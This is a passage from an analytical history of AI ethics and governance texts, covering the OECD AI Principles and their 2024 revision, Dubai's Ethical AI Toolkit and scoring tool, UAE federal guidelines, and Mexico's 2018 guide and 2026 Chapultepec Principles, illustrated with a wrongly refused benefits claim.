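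The scientific panel has the narrower job of helping to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI. Its members can send the Commission's AI Office a formal alert, without being asked, if they suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. In its call for members, the European Commission (2025) set the panel's size at 60, required members to have a doctorate or equivalent experience and to be independent of every AI provider, and reserved 80 per cent of the places for experts from the EU and associated countries. Terms last 24 months and are renewable.

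In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, written for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Shrishak urged the Commission to exclude conflicts of interest entirely because he believed they could not be managed. He thought this practical because European governments already fund enough excellent academics to fill the panel. The difficulty is deciding which ties to industry count as conflicts. A rule against working for a provider would have kept Google's employee off the expert group, but it might not have excluded a professor whose laboratory Google helped fund. That would depend on how strictly the Commission interprets "independence".

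## 2018–2026: the OECD AI Principles

The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019, six weeks after the EU expert group published its guidelines. These were the first AI principles that governments negotiated with one another. The drafters qualified almost every duty, which helps explain how the United States, Brazil and most EU governments could accept the same text. Legislators have since copied the OECD's definition of an AI system into binding laws, but the principles themselves carry no penalties.

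### How governments agreed on the text

In May 2018, two years after the OECD began working on AI with Japan's encouragement, its Committee on Digital Economy Policy decided to form an expert group to work out what the principles should cover. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the principles, comes with a short history of their drafting. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times, in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai that February.

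The committee then wrote a draft based on the experts' final paper, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March, about a month after the Dubai meeting. According to the OECD's list of participants, the South Korean vice-minister Wonki Min chaired both the expert group and the committee. That probably helped keep the experts' ideas in the text during the negotiation, but it also means that a government official led the group that was supposed to advise governments.

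The OECD's history mentions consultation but no disagreements, so the participants' public statements are the best guide to what each side wanted. The American position is the clearest. The journalist Steven Lohr, in an article excerpted in *A.I. and Privacy Concerns Get White House to Embrace Global Cooperation* (Dissent, 2019), reported that the Trump administration had dropped its hands-off approach in September 2018, the month the experts first met, and begun working closely with the OECD. Delcker (2019) wrote in *US to endorse new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* that the administration had "finally" found an international agreement it could support.

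Alexander (2019), an official at the US Department of Commerce, wrote in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* that the United States joined because OECD members share democratic values and a commitment to innovation, and because it could keep promoting a "pro-innovation agenda" there. The technology policy site Project DISCO reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, welcomed the Recommendation in Paris as "a historic step". But he also warned against regulation that stifles innovation, according to VentureBeat's *OECD releases AI recommendations for 36 nation states*.

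American companies wanted much the same thing. The United States Council for International Business (USCIB, 2019) said some of its members had served in the expert group and contributed directly to the principles. It praised the principles as "not prescriptive".

The final text suited this position well. It says governments should review their rules "to encourage innovation and competition", and none of its ten principles recommends passing a law on AI. But the preamble says "new approaches" may be necessary, so the European Commission could propose the AI Act two years later without contradicting anything it had supported in Paris. The text's fit with the American position does not prove that American officials wrote the permissive clauses, since Japan also preferred voluntary rules and a text that 42 governments had to accept was unlikely to be strict.

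### What a country commits itself to

An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment, with an expectation that countries "will do their best" to carry it out, whereas an OECD Decision legally binds every member that does not abstain. Both OECD members and non-members can accept the Recommendation on AI. Countries that have formally done so are called "adherents", and they face no penalty beyond embarrassment if they ignore it.

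Adherents agree to promote and implement five principles for trustworthy AI and to follow five recommendations in their own policies. The OECD calls all ten its AI Principles. The OECD also calls directly on "AI actors", the organisations and individuals that play an active role in an AI system's life, including those that only deploy it. Companies cannot adhere to an OECD Recommendation, so for them the principles amount to a request from governments.

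The OECD had some reason to expect that non-binding AI principles would be enough to start with. Its 1980 Privacy Guidelines were also non-binding, but Project DISCO notes that they underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

### The principles and their qualifying words

The table gives the five principles for trustworthy AI as they stand in the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

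| Principle | Who should act | What they should do | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | All stakeholders | Pursue good outcomes for people and the planet, such as less inequality | None, but the outcomes are only examples |
| Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | AI actors | Respect these values and provide safeguards such as human oversight | Safeguards "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art" |
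| Transparency and explainability | AI actors | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, explain its outputs, and give people it harms the information to challenge them | All information "appropriate to the context"; explanations "where feasible and useful" |
| Robustness, security and safety | Nobody named | Make sure systems work properly and that people can override, repair or retire harmful ones | No "unreasonable" risks; mechanisms "as appropriate"; protection of reliable information "where technically feasible" |
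| Accountability | AI actors | Answer for the system, keep records that make its outputs traceable, and manage its risks | "based on their roles, the context, and consistent with the state of the art"; for managing risks, also "their ability to act" |

The first principle has the fewest qualifications and is the least useful. "Stakeholders" include everyone AI affects, so a woman wrongly refused benefits by an AI system has the same duty of "responsible stewardship" as the company that built the system.

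Some of the qualifying words are sensible. "Context" lets a film service explain less about its suggestions than a benefits office must explain about a refusal. Under "the state of the art", developers don't have to give explanations that nobody yet knows how to produce, but they must explain more as methods improve. The problem is that the organisation running the system judges all this for itself. An explanation of a refused claim is useful to the claimant, but an office that wants fewer appeals may not find it useful, and the clause doesn't specify whose view counts.

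The recommendations to governments contain a different kind of escape, since several only ask a government to think about something.

| Recommendation | What governments should do | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|
| Investing in AI research and development | Fund research, open-source tools and open datasets, and encourage private investment | "should consider" public investment |
| Fostering an inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem | Widen access to data, computing power and networks, and help people share data safely | "as appropriate"; "should consider" data trusts, which manage data on behalf of a group |
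| Shaping an enabling interoperable governance and policy environment | Let developers test AI in controlled settings, adapt existing rules, and keep them compatible with other countries' rules | "should consider" experiments; "as appropriate", three times |
| Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Teach people to use AI, and support workers who lose their jobs to it | "take steps"; "aim to ensure" that the benefits are fairly shared |
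| International co-operation | Develop global technical standards and comparable statistics, and share knowledge | Sharing knowledge "as appropriate" |

Under the first recommendation, governments need only consider funding research, so a government that considers a research fund and rejects it has still complied. The fourth is firmer because governments "should" equip people with the skills to use AI, though they can decide how much help to give.

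### What changed between 2019 and 2024

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and much of the remaining text in May 2024. The 2019 definition covered systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". That fitted a credit-scoring system better than a chatbot, which produces text and in effect has objectives that its developers never fully spell out. Under the new definition, a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which can include content. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and it may keep changing after deployment.

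The word "infers" may also have narrowed the definition in one respect. The housing office's points-based spreadsheet arguably met the old definition, because it makes recommendations for an objective that people chose. It is harder to argue that the spreadsheet infers how to produce a ranking when an official typed in the formula. The OECD did not list narrowing the definition among its aims for the revision, but the AI Act, which adopted the new definition, excludes such a spreadsheet.

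The main changes of May 2024 were these:

| Subject | 2019 text | 2024 text | The OECD's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | "protecting natural environments" | Adds "environmental sustainability" | The subject had become more important |
| Misuse | Systems should stay safe under "foreseeable use or misuse" | AI actors should also have safeguards against misuse, intentional or not, and against uses nobody intended | People can turn adaptable systems to new tasks |
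| Disinformation | Not mentioned | AI actors should address false information "amplified by AI" while respecting free expression | Generative AI produces convincing fakes |
| Override and decommissioning | Only a remark that a system can be retired at any point | Mechanisms to override, repair or retire a system that risks "undue harm" or behaves in undesired ways | Debate about loss of human control, including at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 |
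| Traceability and risk management | Under robustness | Under accountability | They matter for every principle |
| Bias | "bias" | "harmful bias" | The concern is bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination |

The reasons given in the table come from the OECD's documents on the revision. Smaller additions included open-source tools, social protection for displaced workers, and labour and intellectual property rights.

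Moving traceability to another heading changed hardly anything about how organisations should behave. AI actors still have to keep track of their datasets, processes and decisions, as they had to in 2019.

The clause on override is new in substance, but it assigns the duty to no one. AI actors "should ensure" traceability, whereas mechanisms for shutting down a harmful system simply "should be in place". If a company sells a system to a benefits office and neither builds a way to switch it off, each can claim the other was responsible. The clause was a reasonable response to the worry about losing control of AI, but the OECD could have strengthened it by naming who has to act.

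For the woman whose claim the benefits system refused, the most important change is to the transparency principle, and it helps her in one way but weakens her position in another. Under the 2019 version, people in her position were to be able to challenge an outcome on the basis of "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 version adds the sources of the data, which she needs because the error is in a stranger's credit record. But it also limits the plain explanation to cases "where feasible and useful". The only unconditional requirement is to give her information that enables her to challenge the output, and that information need not be plain or cover the factors. The OECD describes these changes as clarification, but they make it slightly easier for an office to tell claimants very little.

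### From Paris to the G20 and into law

The OECD (2019) announced that its 36 members had adopted the principles, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. In June 2019 the trade and digital ministers of the G20, which includes China, Russia and India, issued AI principles drawn from the OECD's, and the G20 leaders welcomed them at their Osaka summit that month. This took the text well beyond the OECD's membership, but welcoming the principles is a weaker commitment than adhering to the Recommendation. The G20 principles are also a separate document, so the OECD's revisions did not change them.

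The number of adherents has grown slowly. By December 2023 there were 46, made up of the OECD's 38 members, which by then included Colombia and Costa Rica, and eight other countries. The new adherents were Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine. In January 2026, the OECD's overview of the principles gave the number as 47. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counts Saudi Arabia as one of ten adherents from outside the OECD, which would make 48. The overview may have been out of date.

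The OECD's definition of AI has influenced law more than its principles have. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both use the 2023 version, and the OECD says that jurisdictions including the United States and the United Nations use its definition and its account of a system's life cycle in rules or guidance. This helps companies that sell the same product in several countries, because they don't have to work out from scratch each time whether it counts as AI. But a definition only settles what a rule covers. The AI Act imposes heavy fines for breaching some of its duties, while another government could use the same definition in a voluntary code.

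The principles have had a looser influence. British ministers based their non-binding principles for regulators on the OECD's, and Israel's government drew on the OECD principles for a similar scheme. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that their national AI strategies also drew on them.

Canada and France founded a companion body, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, for joint research and pilot projects. It started work in June 2020 with the OECD as host. The United States had been the only G7 country to stay out, but it agreed to join a few weeks before the launch. According to WIC News' *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), Kratsios said the reason was that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's use of technology against civil liberties. The partnership merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024. According to the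 OECD, it had 46 member countries after Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. Some members were not adherents to the Recommendation. India, Senegal and Serbia belonged to the partnership in 2024 but had not accepted the Recommendation by the end of 2023.

In September 2026 the G20 countries endorsed a second set of guidelines, proposed by the United States. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that the "Carolina Principles" call for sector-by-sector rules and discourage new regulatory bodies for AI. They are not binding either. France, Germany and Italy endorsed them as G20 members, although the EU already had a law covering all sectors and an AI Office to help enforce it. Governments evidently find it easy to sign a voluntary text that does not match their own laws, which is also a reason for caution about the unanimous welcome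 of 2019.

### How the OECD checks on implementation

The OECD tracks how governments apply the Principles mostly by asking them. Twice a year it invites official contacts in about 70 jurisdictions to report their AI policies through a structured survey, and it publishes the answers in a database. In January 2024 the database contained 1,020 initiatives, 850 of them reported by the adherents and the EU.

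These answers were the main evidence for the five-year review that the OECD (2024) sent to ministers before the revision. The review concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation and that the text was still "fit for purpose overall". It reported that "evidence indicates progress" for each of the ten principles and identified no country or principle as having gone backwards.

Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, and 41 adherents to the Principles had one by the start of 2024. But almost anything can count as an "initiative". Examples include a Dutch requirement that public authorities assess how their algorithms affect fundamental rights, which may well protect people, and a British online survey that drew just over 400 responses. Counting initiatives shows that governments are busy with AI, but not whether an office that refuses a claim now gives better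 reasons than it did in 2019.

Some of the examples also predate the Recommendation. The review cites a 2016 French law under transparency and includes Japan's 2017 research guidelines among those "largely aligned" with the OECD's principles.

The OECD also sent adherents a questionnaire in December 2023. Most of those that replied were positive about the principles, as one would expect from governments describing their own policies to an organisation they belong to. Their complaints are more informative because they had less reason to make them. Some said the principles were too general to turn easily into practical measures, and others said they lacked expertise or money. Several thought that dealing with the risks would require regulation as well as principles.

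In the questionnaire, 17 respondents answered a question about the greatest opportunities from generative AI, and only seven answered the one about its greatest risks. The review states that "most Adherents" considered threats to cybersecurity and disinformation the main risks, but seven replies from 46 adherents can't support that, although the G7 governments had separately named disinformation as a priority.

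The OECD cannot send inspectors, but a public database at least allows a journalist or a rival party to check whether a ministry has exaggerated. The review also found that few countries evaluated their own AI strategies, and few had begun to track AI's effect on jobs.

The OECD has since looked for evidence that does not depend on governments. It runs a monitor of AI incidents based on international media reports, which records the harm journalists notice, not whether anyone followed the principles. In 2026 it also had an index that scores countries' implementation of the Recommendation using indicators from many sources. That should make it harder for a government to score well just by announcing a strategy. But the index is also meant to give an overview of national "AI ecosystems", and a country can have plenty of computing power and skilled engineers and still treat benefit claimants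 badly.

The next review is due by May 2029. After that, the OECD needs to report only once every ten years, a long interval given that the text needed a new definition after four years.

### Six steps for companies

Adherents had asked for more practical help, including guidance for businesses, and in 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence here means that a company looks for harm it causes or might cause and addresses it. The guidance combines the AI Principles with the OECD's older Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and, like them, is voluntary.

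The OECD sets out six steps. As an illustration, suppose a company sells benefits offices the system that confused the woman with a debtor.

1. **Embed responsible conduct in policies and management.** The company adopts a rule on mistaken identity and puts a senior manager in charge of it.
2. **Identify and assess actual and potential harm.** Its engineers test how often the system mixes up people with similar names, and the manager asks claimants' groups what a wrongful refusal does to a household.
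3. **Cease, prevent and mitigate the harm.** The engineers make the matching stricter. The company could also refuse to supply offices that reject claims without a human check.
4. **Track the results.** A few months later the engineers count the mistaken matches again.
5. **Communicate what the company has done.** It publishes the error rates from before and after the change.
6. **Provide for remediation, or co-operate in it, when appropriate.** The company gives each office a list of past claims that the fault may have affected, so that officials can reopen them.

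The last step is the most valuable addition because, under the Recommendation's principles, people should have the means to challenge an output, but nobody has to correct the mistake. The OECD justifies the guidance by arguing that other frameworks for managing AI risk deal less fully with remedies and with consulting the people affected. Each step also starts with a guide to related provisions in those frameworks, so a company that already follows one can see what it still has to do.

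OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that lobbied over the text for two years, called the result disappointing but useful. It liked the emphasis on consulting affected people at every step and the range of companies covered, from suppliers of finance, hardware and data, through developers, to users such as banks and hospitals.

Its main complaint was that the guidance does not list the harms AI can do to human rights, workers, competition and the environment, or give enough examples of them. A small software company may not know where to look for harms, and a list of common ones would give it a starting point. The OECD could answer that the second step requires each company to look for the harms in its own business, and that any list would soon be out of date, which is a fair point for a large firm with a human rights department. OECD Watch expects some of this information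 from the online case studies that the OECD plans to add.

OECD Watch also wanted the OECD to state openly how weak other standards and laws are on remedies, which it thought the final text only implies. Its remaining criticism was that the guidance overlooks governments that use AI, including repressive ones that may abuse it. This gap matters in democracies too. The company in the example can find the fault, fix it and hand over the list of suspect claims, but the guidance is for companies, and only the benefits office can reopen the woman's claim and pay her.

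## 2018–2026: ethics guidelines and boards in Dubai and Mexico

Dubai and Mexico wrote guidance for government offices that use AI before the OECD wrote its 2026 guidance for companies. Dubai published a toolkit of principles, guidelines and a scoring tool in January 2019, then appointed an advisory board that has probably stopped meeting. Mexico's federal government issued a guide for its agencies in 2018 and ten new principles in 2026, but apparently never appointed an ethics council. All these texts are voluntary, although one Dubai agency made the toolkit compulsory for its own systems.

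### Dubai's Ethical AI Toolkit

Dubai, one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has its own government. Smart Dubai, the office responsible for the emirate's digital services, launched the Ethical AI Toolkit on 8 January 2019. In its announcement, Smart Dubai (2019) argued that AI was not yet mature enough for fixed rules but that organisations still needed guidance. It worried that each company would otherwise settle ethical questions in its own way, and that some would hold back research because they could not predict what the government would do. The office consulted public bodies such as the health and transport authorities, and companies including Microsoft, IBM and Google. It named no charities, trade unions or consumer groups.

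In early 2019, Andrew Collinge, an adviser to Smart Dubai, explained why a city should work on AI ethics. Much of AI's effect is on city services, and he thought national and international bodies were too remote to learn from the people building and running those services.

The toolkit consists of principles, more detailed guidelines, and a self-assessment tool. The principles fall into four groups. *Case study of the U4SSC Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities* (Song, 2023) sets them out in full.

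| Group | Principles |
|---|---|
| Ethics | AI systems should be fair, accountable and transparent, and as explainable as the technology allows |
| Security | People should be able to control AI systems, which should be safe and secure and unable to hurt, destroy or deceive anyone on their own |
| Humanity | AI systems should have human values and benefit society, and there should be a plan for a future of increasingly intelligent AI |
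| Inclusiveness | Governance of AI should be a global effort, its benefits should reach all of society, and systems should promote freedom and dignity and respect privacy |

Dubai's principle of planning for increasingly intelligent AI is unusual. The EU's expert group, which was working on its guidelines at about the same time, reduced its discussion of long-term risks to a footnote. But Dubai's principle does not assign the planning to anyone, and a transport authority could hardly do it alone.

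According to Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics*, the toolkit's home page, the guidelines expand only on the "ethics" group. They cover fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability, and the self-assessment tool has the same four parts. Privacy and safety are in other groups, so neither has its own part of the score.

### How the tool scores an answer

An organisation using Smart Dubai's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool* first describes its AI system and classes the system's decisions as non-significant, significant or critical, which determines the guidelines that apply. It then rates its own performance on each guideline. Guidelines with the word "should" carry more weight than those with "should consider". Smart Dubai says that nobody will audit or check the answers.

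A rating of "full" earns 1 point, "partial" earns 0.7 and "none" earns 0. The tool multiplies each rating by the guideline's weight, adds up the results, and divides by the highest possible total:

score = sum of (weight × points) ÷ sum of weights

Smart Dubai rates a score above 70 per cent as decent and one between 50 and 70 per cent as moderate. It advises an organisation that scores below 50 per cent to do more before going ahead.

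Suppose the benefits office that confused a woman with a debtor assesses its system. One guideline is that people should have a way to challenge a significant decision about them. (The wording of this guideline and the two others in the example comes from the federal guidelines of 2022, which drew on Dubai's.) The office accepts challenges, but only by post and within a week, so it rates itself "partial". If a "should" has a weight of 2, the office earns 0.7 × 2, or 1.4 of a possible 2. Adding two more guidelines, and giving "should consider" a weight of 1, produces this result:

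| Guideline | Weight | Self-rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators should provide a way to challenge significant decisions | 2 | Partial (0.7) | 1.4 |
| Operators should tell people when AI has made a significant decision about them | 2 | Full (1) | 2 |
| Operators should consider having human reviewers who can overturn decisions | 1 | None (0) | 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | | **3.4, or 68 per cent** |

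The office is just short of a decent score. If it starts accepting challenges online and gives people a month, it can rate itself "full" on the first guideline and reach 80 per cent. But it would still have no human reviewers, so it could answer the woman's challenge by running the same system on the same credit records. The tool displays alerts for serious gaps only where an organisation has done nothing about a "should" guideline, so the missing reviewers would not trigger one.

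Counting "partial" as 0.7 makes the scale generous. An organisation that rates itself "partial" on every guideline scores 70 per cent, whatever the weights, and changing one rating to "full" moves it into the decent range. An organisation can honestly choose "partial" whether it has barely begun on a guideline or nearly finished.

Smart Dubai warns that even a score of 100 per cent means only that a system meets a minimum set of guidelines, not that it is fully ethical. The tool is probably more useful as a list of things to think about than as a measurement. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, thought the tool's practical examples and case studies might help organisations see what they could do.

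### The AI Ethics Advisory Board

The board first met in March 2019, two months after the toolkit came out. Its job was to advise on how to apply Dubai's existing principles and on what policies might follow. The Japanese council and the EU's expert group, by contrast, wrote their own principles.

Smart Dubai (2019) named twelve members in its report of the meeting. Younus Al Nasser, the office's assistant director general, was chair, and two other members also worked there. Four more came from Dubai's police, its electricity and water authority, its electronic security centre and a government policy school. Cyrus Hodes belonged to the OECD's expert group on AI. The remaining four worked for IBM, Microsoft, Google and the law firm Eversheds Sutherland.

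None of the board's twelve members held a post in ethics, and none represented residents, workers or consumers, although Collinge called the board "deliberately diverse", with experts in law, technology and ethics. The members from Microsoft and Google handled their companies' relations with governments. The board was useful for finding out what agencies and suppliers were willing to do, but it was badly placed to criticise either. Its chair also helped to run the office whose toolkit the board was reviewing.

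In February 2020 the board met to discuss the toolkit's first year. Smart Dubai (2020) reported that organisations had used the tool on 18 projects. Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority accounted for 15 of them and had made the toolkit mandatory for all its AI systems. Smart Dubai's AI laboratory had developed the other three with government agencies: a school finder, a system to detect when emergency patients are getting worse, and one to assess the risk of customs declarations.

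The transport authority's staff said the tool had revealed ethical gaps they had missed, which is the best evidence that it did some good. But the announcement doesn't identify any of the gaps or say whether anyone fixed them. All 18 projects were government projects, although the toolkit was also meant for companies. The announcement also reported 17,178 visits to the guidelines' web pages, which shows some curiosity about the guidelines but not that anyone used them.

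Song, who worked for the office's successor, Digital Dubai, wrote in 2023 that various sectors had adopted the principles "efficiently and effectively". Song's evidence was mostly the figures from 2020. Song also mentioned hundreds of uses of AI in Dubai in the decade before the case study, so 18 assessments probably covered only a small part of the AI in use.

### Whether the board still meets

Al Bawaba's *Smart Dubai's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Advisory Board Convenes for Its 2nd Meeting* (2020), a press release, describes the board's meeting on 13 August 2020. Members reviewed 18 proposals from companies for tools that could detect bias, protect privacy or explain algorithms. The accounting firm PwC presented on auditing AI, and a board member reported on the cybersecurity and ethics of contact tracing during the pandemic. Smart Dubai planned to survey how government and business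 used AI, partly to prepare for possible regulation.

The last publicly recorded meeting was in 2021. In *An Update on Our Next Steps Towards Safe and Fair AI*, Digital Dubai credits the meeting with starting a training course for officials and others who make decisions about AI. Digital Dubai was also planning three trials of AI assurance, in which outsiders check a system and report whether it is fair, safe or reliable. Outside checks would have fixed the tool's main weakness, which is that it relies on organisations to assess themselves.

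Nothing suggests that the board has met since, and it has probably lapsed. In 2023, Song still described it as critical to overseeing ethical AI, but mentioned none of its meetings or decisions. In 2019, Collinge wondered whether anyone would still be focused on the toolkit in three years, and thought other policies might work better.

Dubai created other policies and bodies, mostly to speed up the use of AI. It opened the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence in June 2023. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai AI Centre* lists developing AI legislation among the plans for the centre. In 2025 the crown prince approved a taskforce to help 27 government entities adopt AI faster, according to Middle East AI News' *Dubai announces task force to accelerate AI adoption* (2025). The newest city framework, from April 2026, is meant to connect agencies' separate AI projects,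 according to Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI Integration Matrix Framework to accelerate AI adoption*.

Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025) announced an AI Policy for Government Entities in April 2025. The policy is based on explainability, human-centricity, interoperability and proactive regulation. Only explainability was also among the four themes of the 2019 guidelines. The State of AI report, launched with the policy, examined more than 100 uses of AI in government, including some in recruitment, where an unfair system can do a good deal of harm.

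The Dubai AI Seal, a certificate for companies that the city introduced in January 2025, may turn out to be the measure with the most force. In Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance calls on government entities to contract AI certified suppliers*, from October 2025, the finance department tells agencies to use suppliers that hold the seal. Companies can ignore a voluntary toolkit without penalty, but they will not want to lose government contracts. The criteria on the *Dubai AI Seal* page include data security, the number of AI specialists a company employs, its partnerships and the maturity of its projects. A large, well-connected supplier could do well on most of these even if its system treats people unfairly.

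### The federal guidelines and charter

The UAE's federal government has its own texts, which are easy to confuse with Dubai's because much of the wording is the same. The UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022) contains eight principles. The first four repeat the themes of Dubai's guidelines, and the others cover robustness and safety, human-centred AI, the environment, and privacy, with details on safety and privacy that Dubai's guidelines did not give. The UAE AI Office's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool* is nearly identical to Dubai's scoring tool, and the office likewise does not check the answers.

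The federal guidelines are non-binding and apply only to AI systems that make or inform significant decisions, such as whether to dismiss an employee. A chatbot that follows fixed rules does not count as AI, and the housing office's points-based spreadsheet presumably would not either.

For the woman at the benefits office, the guidelines are firmer about appeals than about explanations. The office should tell her that AI made the decision and give her a convenient way to challenge it. Under the explainability principle, significant decisions "should be explainable" as far as technology allows, but in the accompanying guidelines the office only "should consider" letting her request the reasoning and "could consider" describing how the system works in general. In one of the document's examples, a person refused a credit card learns which factors the algorithm used but not why it refused.

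The later federal charter, *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (UAE Government, 2024), is vaguer. It has twelve principles, according to Zawya's *Dubai leads the charge in AI ethics and data governance*. In the transparency clause, the country "seeks to create a clear understanding" of how AI systems make decisions. The clause on human oversight stresses the value of human judgement. Neither clause requires an office to do anything specific, so an office could hardly break them.

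The director of Dubai's AI centre told Zawya that the emirate would abide by the charter. Dubai and the federal government therefore influenced each other, since federal officials had earlier used Dubai's guidelines and worked with its AI laboratory to develop their own. The overlap can make it hard to tell what an agency has promised. For example, Dubai Culture's *ISO 42001 AI policy* commits the emirate's culture authority to "the AI Ethics Guidelines", which could mean either the city's or the federal ones.

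### Mexico's guide of 2018

Mexico's government published principles and an impact analysis guide for federal agencies in November 2018. The OECD policy database entry *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems* lists three responsible offices: the president's national digital strategy office, the ministry in charge of the civil service, and an AI subcommittee of the interministerial commission on electronic government. Expert groups also contributed.

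The guide had five objectives:

- **Impact:** monitor and evaluate AI systems to make sure they achieve the expected results.
- **Transparency:** explain to users how a system reaches decisions, and its expected benefits and risks.
- **Privacy:** build control over data, and consent to its use, into a system's design.
- **Equality:** reduce the risk of discrimination from biased data.
- **Due process:** let people dispute decisions that AI systems make.

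These are practical aims for an agency, and the last would have let the woman at the benefits office contest the refusal. But the OECD classes the guide as self-regulation, so each agency could decide whether to apply it.

The guide was also poorly timed. President Enrique Peña Nieto's government issued it in its last weeks, before Andrés Manuel López Obrador took office on 1 December 2018. The guide was voluntary, and the new administration had not written it and had no particular reason to promote it. When the OECD last updated its entry on the guide, in September 2022, nobody had evaluated it. The entry gives no end date, so the government may never have withdrawn the guide. But the principles of 2026 do not mention it, which suggests that it had little influence left by then.

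Other organisations worked on AI policy in the meantime. The OECD's *Los Principios y Guía de Análisis de Impacto* lists proposals from the National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence among related Mexican initiatives. The alliance coordinated experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and worked with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

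### The Chapultepec Principles

On 29 January 2026, Mexico's Ministry of Science, Humanities, Technology and Innovation (Secihti) and Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications (ATDT) presented the *Principios de Chapultepec* (2026) at the National Museum of Anthropology in Mexico City. The declaration contains ten principles in Spanish and English.

| Principle | What it asks for |
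|---|---|
| 1. AI must expand rights, never reduce them | Continuous checks for bias and exclusion, and no deliberate use of AI to mislead the public |
| 2. Every AI-assisted decision must have human accountability | Clarity about who designs, decides, supervises and answers for the effects |
| 3. If a decision cannot be explained, it should not be automated | People can know that a system was involved, reasonably understand the decision and reconstruct the process |
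| 4. AI is best governed through collective decision-making | Permanent forums for citizens, academics, communities, civil society and business |
| 5. AI is only valuable if it generates well-being for everyone | Judging AI by its public value as well as its efficiency |
| 6. Before automating, understand who and what it will affect | Assessment of social, territorial and environmental effects, before and during use |
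| 7. Strategic technology must respond to the country's needs | Public infrastructure that helps Mexico make its own decisions about technology |
| 8. AI requires stronger education and knowledge | Training at all levels, retraining for workers, and research across disciplines |
| 9. AI must reflect cultural and linguistic diversity | Stronger Indigenous languages, and collections of text and speech for AI systems to learn from |
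| 10. Data are a public good | Good-quality, representative and secure data, and respect for privacy and the public interest |

Secihti and ATDT's launch statement, *Presentan Declaración de ética y buenas prácticas para el uso y desarrollo* (2026), calls the principles a non-binding guide. Public institutions, companies and civil society organisations can adopt them voluntarily. Science minister Rosaura Ruiz Gutiérrez described the declaration as a roadmap for public policy.

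The third principle is strict for a voluntary text because it has no exception for cases where an explanation is not feasible. If the benefits office could not explain how its system reached a refusal, it should not have automated the decision. The office would also have to tell the woman what sources the result was based on, which could lead her to the stranger's credit record. Under the second principle, there would then be procedures to review and correct the decision.

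An agency could get round this in at least two ways. The heading covers only automated decisions, so the agency could have an official sign off on a score that neither of them understands. That would break the more detailed text, which applies to any decision a system supports. Under that text, the agency could still argue about what it means to understand a decision "reasonably". A supplier can nearly always give some account of why its system produced a result, and the principle includes no test of whether that account is true.

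The Spanish and English versions also differ in how firmly they state the principles. The third principle's heading says *no debe* ("must not") in Spanish but "should not" in English. The second principle is firmer in English, which says that review and correction procedures "must always be in place", while the Spanish only describes them as existing. These differences matter less than they would in a law, where they could decide a case, but how firm a duty seems to an agency will depend on which version it reads.

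### What changed between the two Mexican texts

The 2026 principles cover most of the older guide's objectives, but not always in the same way.

| Subject | 2018 guide | 2026 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who should follow them | Federal agencies | Public institutions, companies and civil society organisations |
| Impact | Monitor whether systems achieve the expected results | Assess social, territorial and environmental effects before and during use |
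| Explanation | Explain the decision process, benefits and risks to users | Do not automate decisions that nobody can explain |
| Personal data | Control and consent | Privacy, security and the public interest |
| Challenging decisions | Individuals can dispute a decision | Review procedures and means of correction, with no mention of who can start them |

The new text is broader and in places more ambitious, but it gives individuals less to rely on. It no longer includes consent, and it would allow a review procedure that only officials can start. Under such a procedure, an official who trusts the system may never open the woman's file.

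Several of the additions concern the country or its communities rather than the individual. Technological autonomy is the most political of these. ATDT's goals include it, and the launch statement mentions technological sovereignty. It also affects whether a government can explain its decisions, because a government that rents a foreign company's system may be unable to find out how it works if the company refuses to say. But a state that owns its systems can also keep them secret, so autonomy helps the public only if agencies also follow the principles on explanation and accountability.

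The principle on Indigenous languages addresses a practical problem, which is that an AI system trained almost entirely on Spanish will probably serve a Nahuatl speaker badly, even if its designers want it to be fair. Fixing this requires recordings and texts from people who speak the language. The principle does not say that communities should decide how others use this material, and the tenth principle calls data a public good. Together, these could leave communities open to uses they did not agree to, as happened to the Havasupai when American researchers used their blood samples for studies the donors had not approved.

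Collective decision-making is the addition the government has done least to put into practice. Secihti and ATDT wrote the principles together, and their statement mentions no public consultation. They presented the finished principles at a forum of legislators and specialists, with panels on the state and citizens, social rights, and national development. That forum is a start, but the fourth principle calls for permanent ones. It doesn't specify who would organise them or whether the government would have to respond to their recommendations.

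### No ethics council, and a bill in the Senate

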